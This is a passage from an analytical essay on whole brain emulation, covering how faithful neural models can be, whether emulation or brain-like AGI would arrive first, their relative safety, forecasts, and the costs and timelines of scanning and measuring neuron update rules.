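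But a score of 0.65 means the model explains only about 42 per cent of the variation that a perfect model could. The microscopes scanned the neurons about six or seven times a second, too slowly to time individual spikes. More importantly for emulation, the model's neurons don't influence one another. Each one takes its input from the shared core, so silencing one would not change the others. By the definitions used for emulation, the model is therefore a simulation of the visual cortex rather than an emulation.

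Similar work on people must use coarser recordings. Meta trained TRIBE v2 on brain scans of more than 700 volunteers to predict how the brain responds to sights, sounds and language. Meta is also funding the Digital Brain Project, in which nine research groups will each receive $500,000 to collect recordings for an open model, according to the Rothschild Hospital Foundation (2026).

Stanford University announced its own project on 2 November 2026. It plans to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, as reported in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person. Volunteers will lie in a powerful MRI scanner, which locates activity to about a millimetre, and wear a helmet that measures magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond, in either order. One aim, according to Chan's *University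 launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026), is to predict where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. On 11 November the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit volunteers.

Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model forced to match both kinds of recording, along with behaviour, will resolve finer detail than either scanner can. The hope is that this detail will rival what electrodes inside the brain record. The hypothesis is bold because many different firing patterns among the thousands of neurons in a cubic millimetre would look the same from outside. A review led by Ruohan Zhang at Warwick argues that measurement limits such models more than computing power does, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*.

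### Why a match may not last

A model can match brain recordings even if its mechanisms are wrong. One recent study built "digital twins" of 6,986 people, each with 90 brain regions, and adjusted them until they reproduced each person's scans. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* points out that such a model can reproduce a signal without identifying every process behind it. Two models with different mechanisms may both fit all the recorded data but make different predictions once the person takes a new drug or learns a new language. Recordings also miss whatever the brain isn't using at the time.

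Errors can also compound. Wang's model receives the real video and the mouse's actual movements at every moment, so a bad prediction doesn't make the next one worse. An emulated mouse would choose its own movements, and a wrong turn would take it somewhere the original never went. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if an imitator errs with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, its expected errors over T steps can grow as fast as εT², instead of εT. In the worst case, an imitator with an error rate of one per thousand steps could make as many as 10 expected errors in a run of 100 steps, instead of 0.1. The usual remedy is to find out what the original would have done in the situations the imitator reached, which is possible only while the original is alive and available.

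A network also can't learn slow effects from short recordings. An hour-long recording, for example, contains no examples of a meal causing an illness five hours later. To learn how a person changes over ten years, the network would need recordings that span years, or rules of plasticity from some other source.

In the discussion of davidad's plan, Lisa Thiergart worried that a network trained on neural activity might seem human while working differently inside, and so behave unpredictably in new situations. Another participant drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle that the simplest way to fake many things is to be them. The principle is more convincing when the tests are more varied, but a model with enough spare capacity can memorise many special cases. A brain scan helps because it constrains the model's internal workings as well as its outputs.

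### Injuries and drugs

If Hanson's argument is right, brains should tolerate considerable disturbance, and in some ways they do. People can lose many scattered neurons without noticing. After a stroke, other parts of the brain can sometimes take over a lost function, which Koene cites as evidence that a mind doesn't depend on one exact set of parts. He also thinks brains use redundant groups of neurons and bursts of spikes to make their signals more reliable.

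The location of the damage matters a great deal, though. The movement problems of Parkinson's disease usually appear only after a third or more of the dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra have died. But a healthy person has only about half a million of those cells, fewer than one in 100,000 of the brain's neurons. Recovery from injury also depends on relearning, which requires plasticity.

The effects of drugs seem to suggest the opposite. A 100-microgram dose of LSD weighs about a fourteen-millionth as much as the brain, yet it can transform perception for eight hours or more. It does this mainly through one metabotropic serotonin receptor. Volunteers who first take ketanserin, which blocks that receptor, feel almost none of LSD's effects.

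The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a small dose can cause a large disturbance if it reaches the same receptor on cells throughout the cortex. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 equally strong synapses, and a model gets the strength of each one wrong by about 20 per cent. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total input is off by about 0.2 per cent. But if the model makes every synapse 20 per cent too strong, the total is off by 20 per cent.

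Mistakes in tracing a connectome are often scattered, so they resemble a mild injury. A mistake about how a receptor works would affect every cell that has it, like a drug that never wears off. Hanson's point about robustness therefore gives some reassurance about errors in the scan, but much less about errors in the model of how cells work.

Careful measurement isn't always enough to copy a neural circuit without understanding it. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a small lobster circuit, and more than 400,000 produced a realistic rhythm, with quite different settings. But Marder's group had already found that a model neuron built from the average of several working settings can fail to behave like any of them. A modeller who measured a few cells of each type and used the mean could make this mistake.

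Emulation therefore probably requires less than a full theory of intelligence, but considerably more than a list of the brain's components. Knowing what those components do would help most in catching errors that affect many cells at once. For example, someone who knew what serotonin does in the cortex might recognise that an emulated person was behaving as if drugged, and would know which receptor to check first.

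## Whether emulation or brain-like AGI would come first

Research aimed at emulation could produce brain-like AGI first, because AI developers can also use findings about what the brain's components do. If neuroscientists worked out how serotonin alters learning in the cortex, for example, an AI company could use the finding to improve a learning algorithm. The company would have an easier job than an emulation team, since its product would have to work but wouldn't have to reproduce a particular person.

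### The spillover argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Before researchers can emulate a person, they will build partial emulations, such as an accurate model of one neuron over several hours, a patch of cortex that learns, or a whole mouse.
2. Some of these will contain mechanisms that make people intelligent.
3. AI developers can use those mechanisms without the rest of the brain, and can fill the gaps with ordinary machine learning.
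4. They will do this faster than the emulation researchers can finish.

Partial emulations are almost unavoidable, because some parts of the problem are much harder than others. Spikes are easier to model than the growth of synapses, and a mouse brain is far easier to scan than a human one. A project could skip partial emulations only if its researchers learned almost nothing until the last few months and then learned everything at once. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes Schons, who on optimistic assumptions puts the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and the first human one in the late 2040s. On that timeline, AI developers would have a decade or so to study a working model of a mammal's brain.

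It is less obvious that the early partial emulations would be worth taking. The fly models built so far barely learn. Even a human emulation, if it stayed accurate for only a minute, would offer an AI company little that language models don't already provide. Language models may lack the brain's way of learning over hours and days, which is the part emulation researchers are furthest from reproducing. If language models do lack it, most of the spillover would come late in the project.

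Engineers might also struggle to learn from a partial emulation. They can read every weight in a language model and still can't extract a theory of intelligence from it. But a company might not need a theory. It could copy a mouse's cortex, multiply the number of neurons and train the result on any task. Byrnes thinks this is impractical, because a modern computer can't run even Pong, a video game from 1972, at full speed if it simulates the game's individual transistors. He concludes that anyone who wants to scale up a brain has to find its algorithm first. His argument doesn't much help the case for emulation coming first, since the same inefficiency would burden a team that tried to emulate a brain without understanding it.

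Neuroscience-inspired AI has more funding than emulation. The 2026 memo puts annual funding specifically for emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars and counts fewer than 500 people working on it. Deutscher reported that Flourish alone has raised $500 million to look for principles in the brain that it can turn into algorithms. Flourish could start using a good learning rule as soon as someone published one.

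Bostrom made an early version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He called the problem technology coupling, meaning that efforts to develop one technology may produce a different one. People who funded emulation because they thought it was safe might get neuroscience-inspired AI, which he suspected was the most dangerous route. Bostrom treated this as a serious possibility, while Byrnes thinks it is close to inevitable. Byrnes believes that anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it already understands it well enough to build AGI, and that somebody will build it.

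In 2026 some AI safety researchers went further and argued that emulation research does more harm than good until it has almost completely succeeded. They reasoned that the great benefit, a person with human values who can think at computer speeds, comes only at the end, while solving anywhere from about 5 to 95 per cent of the problem helps AI developers without producing an emulated person. Because a project this hard is more likely to stall partway than to finish, they expected the research to do net harm even if emulated people would be a great help.

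The percentages are rhetorical, and the conclusion depends on treating all partial progress alike, which Byrnes objects to. A better diamond knife and a rule for how cortical synapses learn are both steps towards emulation, but the knife is not much use for building AGI. Byrnes agrees that a project to emulate people would probably release dangerous capabilities before it finished, but he would rather ask what each piece of research enables.

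An emulation project would struggle to keep its partial emulations secret. It would need many specialists for many years, and they would have to come from open science, where their colleagues would notice them leave. Some would later take jobs elsewhere. Competitors could learn where to look even from a rumour that a method worked.

### How emulation could still come first

The most promising route for emulation is for scanning to run far ahead of theory. Scanning is expensive, but its progress is more predictable than progress in understanding how the cortex learns, because a government that wants 16,000 microscopes can order them. The cost of tracing neurons has also been falling quickly. If several human connectomes were already in storage when somebody understood the cortex, the discovery that made brain-like AGI possible would also provide much of what an emulation still lacked.

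Byrnes considered this case in 2023. He thought emulation still wouldn't win, but that the result might be close to a tie. With very good secrecy and some luck, there might then be a few years in which emulated people existed and brain-like AGI did not. This is the longest lead he thought reasonable to hope for, and he gave several reasons why emulation might instead take years longer even with the connectomes in hand:

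- The natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may be quite different from the way neurons run them, so a person's memories would need translating into a new format, perhaps with losses.
- Engineers might understand most of the algorithm and invent substitutes for the rest, which would be good enough for AGI but not for copying anybody.
- Some memories might depend on information that a connectome omits, such as which genes are active in a neuron.
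- An adult brain has spent decades learning to control one body, and might cope badly with a virtual one.

His condition also looks harder to meet than it did in 2023, when he wrote that it wasn't crazy to hope for a human connectome in the 2030s. By 2026 he was talking about a basic one in 2040, or in 2050 or later if funding was short.

Hanson's view that copying a brain needs almost no theory would put emulation ahead of brain-like AGI rather than level with it, because a team could finish an emulation without understanding the brain's algorithms. The evidence on hormones, receptors and slow chemical traces makes that unlikely. Even if Hanson is right, a team with tools good enough to copy a whole brain must already have had tools good enough to copy a small piece of cortex. Copying without theory would shorten but not eliminate the period in which others could take advantage.

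Slower or restricted AI development would help emulation more than anything else. Governments could ban large training runs and still allow connectomics, which uses different equipment. If emulation received money on the scale of today's AI investment during such a pause, it could arrive much sooner. But a ban on large training runs wouldn't stop theorists from studying the brain's learning algorithm with small models and publishing their results. Byrnes doubts that any government could police this work, and his doubt is reasonable because the work needs little more than a laptop.

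Some supporters of emulation reply that leaks from emulation research into AI hardly matter. If governments leave AI alone, companies will reach AGI without help from neuroscience, and if governments ban it, nobody will be allowed to use what leaks. This reply works if AI is unrestricted. Under a ban, though, a discovery that let a small group build AGI on modest hardware would break the ban, so emulation research would be most dangerous in the same conditions where it would be most useful.

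### AI that owes little to neuroscience

Emulation and brain-like AGI may both arrive after another kind of AGI. The leading AI models draw very little on recent neuroscience and have improved much faster than brain models. In the philosophy paper *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe progress towards emulation as modest compared with deep learning and say that emulation may take decades. The 2026 memo forecasts AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and finds essentially no overlap between that period and the dates experts give for human emulation.

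If these expectations are right, whether emulation or brain-like AGI comes first matters less than it seems from the debate, because AI systems would probably develop either one if people still wanted it. Spillover would be important mainly if language models stalled short of AGI and neuroscience could supply the missing idea.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts have usually put human emulation in the middle of the century or later. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that it would be possible before mid-century if technological trends continued and enough money was available. Sandberg's more explicit model, in *Monte Carlo Model of Brain Emulation Development* (2014), gave a median date of 2064.

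A Monte Carlo model forecasts when emulation will arrive by repeating a calculation thousands of times, each time with randomly drawn values for the unknowns. These include how much computing power an emulation needs, how fast the price of that power falls, and when scanning and neuroscience will be good enough. In each run, emulation arrives when the last requirement is met. The forecast is the spread of dates across all the runs, and the median is the year by which emulation has arrived in half of them.

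This method tends to give later dates than intuition does. If three independent requirements each have an even chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three are ready by then is only one in eight. For the whole project to have an even chance, each requirement would need a 79 per cent chance. The method's weakness is that no formula can predict when neuroscientists will know enough, so someone has to guess a range of dates, and the result depends on that guess.

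Schons's late-2040s date is earlier, but he gives it wide margins. His figures assume that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He says the mouse emulation could take ten years longer than he estimates and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, at up to ten times the cost. In the same Asimov Press essay, he wrote more loosely that a human brain would probably run on a computer within the next few decades. According to the 2026 memo, his target seems to be a generic brain with fixed synapses, so an emulation of a particular person that could also learn would come later still.

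Survey answers depend heavily on who is asked. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and let them choose several. Among attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford, 46 per cent chose whole brain emulation. Only 29 of the 100 most cited AI researchers replied, and none of them chose it. If those 29 were a random sample, this result would still be compatible with support of up to about 10 per cent, which is far below 46 per cent. Neither group was neutral, since the conference-goers had a particular interest in routes to AGI and the cited researchers had built careers on other methods.

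Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts about computers capable of subjective experience for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that such a computer would exist by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2050. Respondents thought the first was more likely to be a machine-learning system than a brain emulation. Because AGI might not be conscious, the survey is better evidence about which technology would come first than about when AGI would arrive.

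The forecast dates for AGI itself have moved much closer. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" to mean a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. On 25 November 2026 he provisionally put the chance of it existing before 2028 at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, uses a stricter definition that covers the full range of human cognitive abilities. He expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (2026).

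An outside panel gave much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) said 2047.

| Forecast | What it dates | Estimate |
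|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | Human emulation | Median 2064 |
| Schons | Human emulation, probably with fixed synapses | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Caviola and Saad, 2025 | A conscious computer of any kind | 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI better than top professionals at all desk work | Median 2047 to 2050, if this century |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human abilities | 2028 to 2029 |
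| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |

So the claim of no overlap is a little too strong. Someone who believed both the outside panel and Schons's optimistic date would expect human emulation and very capable AI at about the same time. But that combines a slow forecast for AI with a fast one for emulation, and the panel's milestone is well beyond AGI as most people define it. Forecasts like the panel's also have a poor recent record. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI the most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Legg and Hassabis lead such a company, so their dates could slip by several years, but even if they slipped by 15, AGI would still come before the earliest date for human emulation.

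### Whether emulation first would be safer

The order matters mainly because many people who worry about AI would prefer emulation to come first. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed three possible advantages: people already know roughly what a human mind can do, an emulated person would inherit human motives, and the change from human to machine intelligence might be slower. Emulation would also give more warning, because the necessary microscopes and emulated animals would have to come first, while brain-like AI might in principle come from a programmer's sudden insight.

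He found none of these decisive. Human motives include ambition and cruelty, and an emulation with small errors might not even have normal human motives. Emulated people would also build more powerful AI, so the world would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Starting with emulation would help only if it made the later transition much safer.

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence and the Importance of Nanoscale Neural Probes* (2017), Daniel Eth compared AGI built from scratch, AGI based loosely on the brain, and whole brain emulation. He agreed with Bostrom that loosely brain-based AGI was the worst of the three. It would be messier than a system designed from scratch, so harder to give chosen values, and it wouldn't automatically have the compassion that an emulated person would. Eth ranked emulation best because emulated people would think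 faster than biological ones and so have a better chance of building the next AI safely. He also argued that emulation would probably depend on tiny probes for recording inside living brains, and he wanted researchers to develop them sooner.

Eth's ranking assumes that the emulation is faithful. A team that can't measure how synapses learn may train a network to supply the missing behaviour, which replaces a human mechanism with an artificial substitute. The result might match a person for 30 seconds and then drift away from that person's behaviour as its artificial learning rules changed it. As the team adds more of these substitutes, the emulation gradually turns into the brain-based AGI that Eth ranked last.

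The 2026 memo gives reasons to be sceptical of even good emulations. Engineers can inspect and test a language model far more freely than a human mind, and will have spent much more effort on making it safe. An emulated person would also be living in circumstances no human has faced, so their decent behaviour beforehand might be a poor guide to how they would act. But being able to inspect a model helps only to the extent that people can interpret what they find, and METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in October 2026 that it couldn't confidently rule out dangerous misalignment in one leading company's models.

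In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg examined the dangers of emulation itself and concluded that it would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They were less sure that it would be safer to scan people before neuroscientists fully understood the brain, but thought it might be, since more emulated people would then exist at the outset. They found that the risk depended heavily on computer security. Emulation looked comparatively safe if owners could protect their machines, and open research would make it safer still. But if attackers could easily steal computing time, emulation could destabilise relations between states, and openness might make matters worse.

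Invented numbers can illustrate how these judgements combine with the spillover argument. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if AI built from scratch comes first and 25 per cent if brain-like AGI does. Suppose also that emulation would carry a 5 per cent risk of its own and cut the later risk from AI to 5 per cent, for a total of just under 10 per cent. A successful push for emulation would then roughly halve the 20 per cent risk from AI built from scratch. But the push might produce brain-like AGI instead, so it would be worth making only if the chance of that was below about 67 per cent.

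The threshold depends heavily on how much the emulated people would help. If they cut the later risk only to 15 per cent, the total risk with emulation would be about 19 per cent, and the push would be worthwhile only if the chance of spillover was below 13 per cent. Byrnes and the other critics of emulation research put that chance far higher, so they could accept nearly everything Eth says about the value of emulated people and still oppose his plan.

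### Byrnes's defence of connectomics

Byrnes nevertheless supports mapping the connectome, one of the most expensive parts of emulation research. He wants scientists to understand the steering subsystem, which produces human drives, before they understand how the cortex learns. He argues that a connectome would help much more with the first than with the second, because the two parts of the brain are built so differently.

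In his account, the cortex runs one learning algorithm nearly everywhere. A wiring diagram of the cortex mostly records what an animal has learned, much like a list of trained weights, and reveals little about the algorithm itself. Neuroscientists have also published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and the MICrONS map already covers a cubic millimetre of it, so a map of the rest would add little that an AI developer could use.

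Byrnes describes the hypothalamus and brainstem as a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. Graduate students carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, and at that rate it would take several centuries to cover them all. A connectome would show researchers which groups to study first, though it wouldn't explain which circuit produces compassion. Byrnes would most like a human connectome, because he suspects human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

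Another reason he gives for supporting this research is that AI companies need a powerful learning algorithm to build AGI, but don't need to know what makes people kind. That knowledge may not exist in time unless someone funds the research separately.

Critics answer that a whole-brain map can't leave out the cortex, and that once the map is public, anyone with decent models of single neurons could try to run part of it. They also distrust judging each project on its merits, because AI safety researchers have often promised that their work would improve safety a lot while speeding up AI only a little, and funders have been poor at spotting when the tradeoff was bad.

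Byrnes has the stronger argument on the narrow question, since MICrONS has yet to deliver most of its promised benefit to AI ten years after it started. But his defence applies best to a bare wiring diagram, and it weakens as a connectome gains the detail needed to emulate a person. That detail includes labels showing which receptors each synapse contains, which would also help researchers match synapses in the cortex to their learning rules.

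This dispute rests on a disagreement about time. Byrnes thinks that AGI within 20 years is more likely than not, and that nobody can postpone it indefinitely, so somebody has to work out how to make it safe. A connectome takes many years to produce and more to interpret, which is a reason to begin now. His opponents doubt that such research will make AGI safe at all. They would prefer to delay AGI as long as possible through treaties, professional norms and public disapproval, and would not give up even a couple of years of delay for a slightly better chance of a technical solution.

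### How much emulation research would hasten AGI

The 2026 memo estimates that a $100 million investment in emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day.

The calculation multiplies two fractions. The first is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, which the memo puts at 3 per cent. A generous count would credit neuroscience with 20 per cent of the major ideas in deep learning over the field's whole history, but only about 5 per cent over the past 15 years and almost none over the last five. The second is the $100 million investment as a share of annual spending on relevant neuroscience, which is about 7 per cent if that spending is $1 billion to $2 billion. The product is 0.21 per cent of a year, or 0.8 days, with a range from 0.2 to 4 days. The time left until AGI cancels out, because a longer wait means more progress to speed up but also makes the $100 million a smaller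 share of total neuroscience spending.

This estimate assumes that neuroscience contributes small, steady improvements, while the spillover argument predicts a sudden large one. The memo also considers that case, supposing a 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that saves AI developers five years. That raises the share from 3 to 10 per cent and the acceleration to about two and a half days. The average is still small, but it now reflects a roughly one in 700 chance that the $100 million brings AGI forward by five years.

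Emulating a person would also cost far more than $100 million. Schons estimates tens of billions. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $30 billion programme would hasten AGI by about eight months at the memo's central rate. The true figure could be much higher, because that rate comes from a period when nobody had a working model of any mammal's brain.

A day is a short time, but the benefit the memo estimates from the same money is also tiny. It argues that emulated people could affect the arrival of advanced AI only if governments had agreed to a worldwide pause. It gives a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful in principle and a 10 per cent chance that such a pause would then be possible, or 1 per cent for both. The $100 million would make emulation available about nine days (0.3 months) earlier, which would matter only if the pause collapsed during those days.

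If the pause has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month and emulation takes *T* months to build, the probability that arriving *Δ* months earlier helps is about *hΔe*^(−*hT*). This is greatest when *h* = 1/*T*. With *Δ* at 0.3 months and *T* at 12 months, the maximum is 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or 0.9 per cent, but the memo uses 0.3 per cent as a more realistic figure. It then assumes that having emulated people in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying 1 per cent by 0.3 per cent by 10 per cent gives a reduction in risk of three in a million.

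That benefit has to be weighed against the acceleration of 0.8 days. If an extra year of preparation for AGI would lower the risk by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days would raise it by about 22 in a million, seven times the benefit. The memo concludes that emulation is a poor use of money, but on its own figures the investment would do more harm than good if an extra year of preparation lowered the risk by more than 0.14 percentage points.

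These figures are too rough to settle the matter, and one of them could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The estimated harm would be cancelled if the chance that emulated people would be useful during a pause were 70 per cent instead of 10, or if the 3 per cent for neuroscience were replaced with zero, the memo's own best single guess.

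## How quickly advanced AI could develop emulation

If AGI arrives before anyone has emulated a human brain, as most forecasts imply, AI systems could take over the remaining research. They could work day and night in very large numbers, but they would still have to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to soak into tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the first human emulation would follow six months later if everything worked the first time, but that more than a year is more plausible.

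### What AI could speed up

Tracing neurons is the clearest example of work that AI could speed up. Experts spent about 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the tracings from the cubic millimetre of human cortex, and at that rate a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. The memo expects advanced AI to make this step almost free.

Before any proofreading, software would have to assign about 10²¹ voxels to neurons. The more efficient current methods use around 1,000 arithmetic operations per voxel, or 10²⁴ in total. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a thousand of them could finish in 12 days for about $560,000. Storing the compressed images for a year would cost much more, about $2.4 billion at cloud prices or $100 million to $500 million on hardware the project owned.

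Other parts of the work depend less on thought:

| Task | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the update rules | Choosing experiments, fitting models | Growing neurons, 1 to 3 months |
| Preparing the brain | Planning, controlling robots | Soaking, swelling and staining the tissue |
| Imaging | Designing better microscopes | Building them and running them |
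| Tracing neurons | Nearly everything | Very little |
| Testing on mice | Analysing the results | Scanning the mice and watching them behave |

The memo assumes superintelligent AI, which would far surpass people and could do all the thinking required very quickly. AGI that only matched people would take longer, unless companies could afford to run a great many copies.

### Six months or several years

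| Stage | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Learning the update rules | 3 to 12 months |
| Scanning, emulating and testing a mouse | 2 to 4 months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 months |
| Total | 7 to 20 months |

These stages mostly have to happen in order. Researchers need update rules before a mouse emulation is worth testing, and they need a working one before they risk destroying a human brain.

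The memo's ranges add up to at least seven months, so six is slightly too short. That best case also assumes that computer simulations can replace most experiments on neurons and that the project spends about $10 billion on equipment. The summary at the top of the memo gives a more cautious estimate of several years.

A few failures would account for much of the difference. Suppose each mouse test has an even chance of exposing a fault, and each fault adds five months, three for new neurons and two for another mouse. Researchers would then need one extra round on average, raising the total from 7 months to 12. If two tests in three exposed a fault, they would need two extra rounds on average, for a total of 17 months.

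Eighty fast microscopes could image a mouse brain in a month. Checking whether the emulation was accurate would be harder. Researchers could record living mice in advance for comparison, but a mouse can't report that its memories seem wrong, and a model that behaves well for a week may drift over a year. The memo suggests that a careful project might also test monkeys. A macaque's brain is roughly a thirteenth the size of a human's, so imaging one would take more than 1,000 microscope-years.

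The memo estimates that all the field's research before AGI would shorten the work by only half a month if AGI is three years away, and by three months if it is 20 years away. According to the memo, better-equipped AI would probably replace most of the earlier results.

### How many microscopes a fast scan needs

Imaging a human brain would take one microscope about 16,000 years, if engineers can combine LICONN's resolution with faster optics. Many microscopes can image different pieces at once, so the time falls in proportion to the number a project buys.

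| Imaging time | Microscopes | Cost of parts | Microscopes for four rounds of staining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,000 | $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion | 64,000 |
| 3 months | 64,000 | $3.2 billion to $6.4 billion | 256,000 |
| 1 month | 192,000 | $9.6 billion to $19.2 billion | 768,000 |

The cost estimates are based on a single round of staining and $50,000 to $100,000 in parts for each microscope. One round can label four to six proteins, so a scan that had to distinguish 20 proteins would need about four rounds.

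Manufacturers now make only a few hundred research microscopes of this kind a year, and at 500 a year, making 64,000 would take 128 years. But the microscopes are fairly simple, and the memo estimates that 2,000 workers could assemble 16,000 of them in three months if suppliers could deliver enough cameras, lasers and precision stages. Factories could build them while other teams were still working out the update rules, but the project would then be spending billions before anyone knew how many proteins the scan had to measure.

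Technicians or robots would cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre and spend 1.5 to 2.5 hours handling each. For a one-year scan, this work would require 1,000 to 2,000 people, including supervisors. The memo allows four to five days for each block to go through every step, including only 6.5 hours for imaging. The imaging estimate is too low, because LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Even with the faster optics, imaging the whole brain would take 16,000 microscope-years, or 117 hours (about five days) per block.

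The memo errs in the other direction on space, overestimating how much is needed. It allows 25 to 30 cubic metres for the blocks in preparation at any one time, assuming each swells to 16 centimetres across. A one-millimetre block that swells 16-fold is 1.6 centimetres across, so the 6,500 blocks would fill about 27 litres. Neither mistake changes the overall timeline much. Its author made these rough estimates with the AI model Claude.

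AI might invent a completely different way to scan a brain. According to the memo, this is unlikely, partly because a scan has to extract petabytes of information from tissue that any intense signal would damage. The amount of information is a weak objection, because sending 2 petabytes over a year takes about 510 megabits a second, which a home internet connection can manage. Getting a sensor close to each of 170 trillion synapses without harming the brain would be much harder. Tiny machines that could do this would be a major invention, so they would probably arrive later than a large factory full of existing microscopes.

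### The cost of measuring update rules

To measure how a neuron learns, technicians would turn human stem cells into a chosen type of neuron and grow them in wells on a plate. Once the neurons had working synapses, the technicians would stimulate them in a set pattern, with chosen neuromodulators present. After a set time, they would preserve the cells and use a microscope to record the molecules inside. Preserving the cells kills them, so following a change through ten points in time takes ten sets of cells.

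The neurons need one to three months to mature. More funding lets a project grow more of them at once, but it doesn't make them mature sooner. If each round of experiments depends on the results of the last and needs a fresh batch that takes three months to grow, researchers can complete only four rounds a year.

Good planning could loosen this limit, which the memo treats as fixed. A laboratory could start new plates every week so that it always had mature neurons available. If one experiment raised a new question about the same type of cell, researchers could begin the next within days. They would have to wait for a new batch only when they needed something they hadn't thought to grow, such as neurons with an altered gene. Planning wouldn't shorten experiments that track slow processes, such as how synapses change over three weeks.

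Another drawback of neurons from stem cells is that after three months they still resemble fetal neurons more than adult ones, so the rules researchers measure in them might not hold in a 70-year-old's brain.

Each measurement would cost about $30 to $100 at scale, but nobody knows how many an emulation would need:

| Measurements | Microscopes | Cost of a one-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | About $5 million |
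| 1 million | 60 | About $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | $0.5 billion to $1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5 billion to $10 billion |
| 10 billion | 600,000 | $0.5 trillion to $1 trillion |

Researchers have used about 100 recordings to describe a classic plasticity rule for one type of synapse, and between 1,000 and 10,000 recordings to fit detailed models of single chemical pathways. According to the memo, nobody has tried to learn the complete rules for even one type of neuron.

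The number of measurements grows quickly because the conditions multiply. Testing 1,000 types of neuron with ten patterns of stimulation, ten mixtures of neuromodulators and ten points in time takes a million measurements. If neuromodulators interact so much that researchers need to test 100 mixtures, and cells vary so much that every measurement has to be repeated ten times, the total is 100 million. The programme would then cost more than the brain scan. AI could reduce the number of measurements by choosing the most informative experiments and predicting the results of others, which is probably its most valuable contribution at this stage.

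Simulating the molecules inside a synapse could replace some of the cell cultures, but it is slow. In a 2025 study, the memo's benchmark, Thomas Bartol and colleagues needed about ten days on one computer to simulate ten seconds of one signalling pathway, which is 86,400 times slower than real time. A simulation long and detailed enough to reveal an update rule would cost $20,000 to $2 million, even with efficient use of graphics chips. Because it would record every molecule at every moment, it might be worth 10 to 100 physical measurements, but physical measurements would usually still be better value for money.

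Better algorithms could change that, and AI might find them. If simulations worked well, researchers might need only two batches of neurons, one to derive the update rules and one to check them, and could finish in three to six months. Without simulations, the memo expects three or four batches and six to 12 months. Much of this work would carry over to the next person, because people's brains probably differ more in their wiring than in their update rules.

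### The case for a rapid breakthrough

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued early on that emulation could follow AGI in *Digital People FAQ* (2021). He thought neuroscientists were nowhere near understanding the brain well enough to emulate it, and that nobody could predict when that would change. He still believed emulated people might exist within a few decades, because advanced AI could speed up science as a whole.

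*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that acceleration. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the research effort that AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year, so the total would grow far faster once AI contributes as much as people do. The paper calculates that total effort would have to grow about 600-fold to produce a century of technological progress in ten years, allowing for discoveries becoming harder to find and researchers duplicating each other's work. Slow experiments might raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, but even the paper's conservative projection is that effort would grow ten-million-fold.

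Sandberg's median date for whole brain emulation is 2064, which is 38 years away. At ten times the normal speed, those 38 years of work would take less than four.

The paper gives several reasons why the need for experiments wouldn't prevent such a boom. Fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, could make a century of progress even if medicine made none. That wouldn't help emulation, because mathematics can't make up for a missing update rule. The paper also argues that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the best experiments and analysing the results. This is a much better argument for fast emulation, since a search that would have needed 40 batches of neurons could then need only four. But the paper accepts that fields dependent on slow experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less than others.

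### The case for a longer wait

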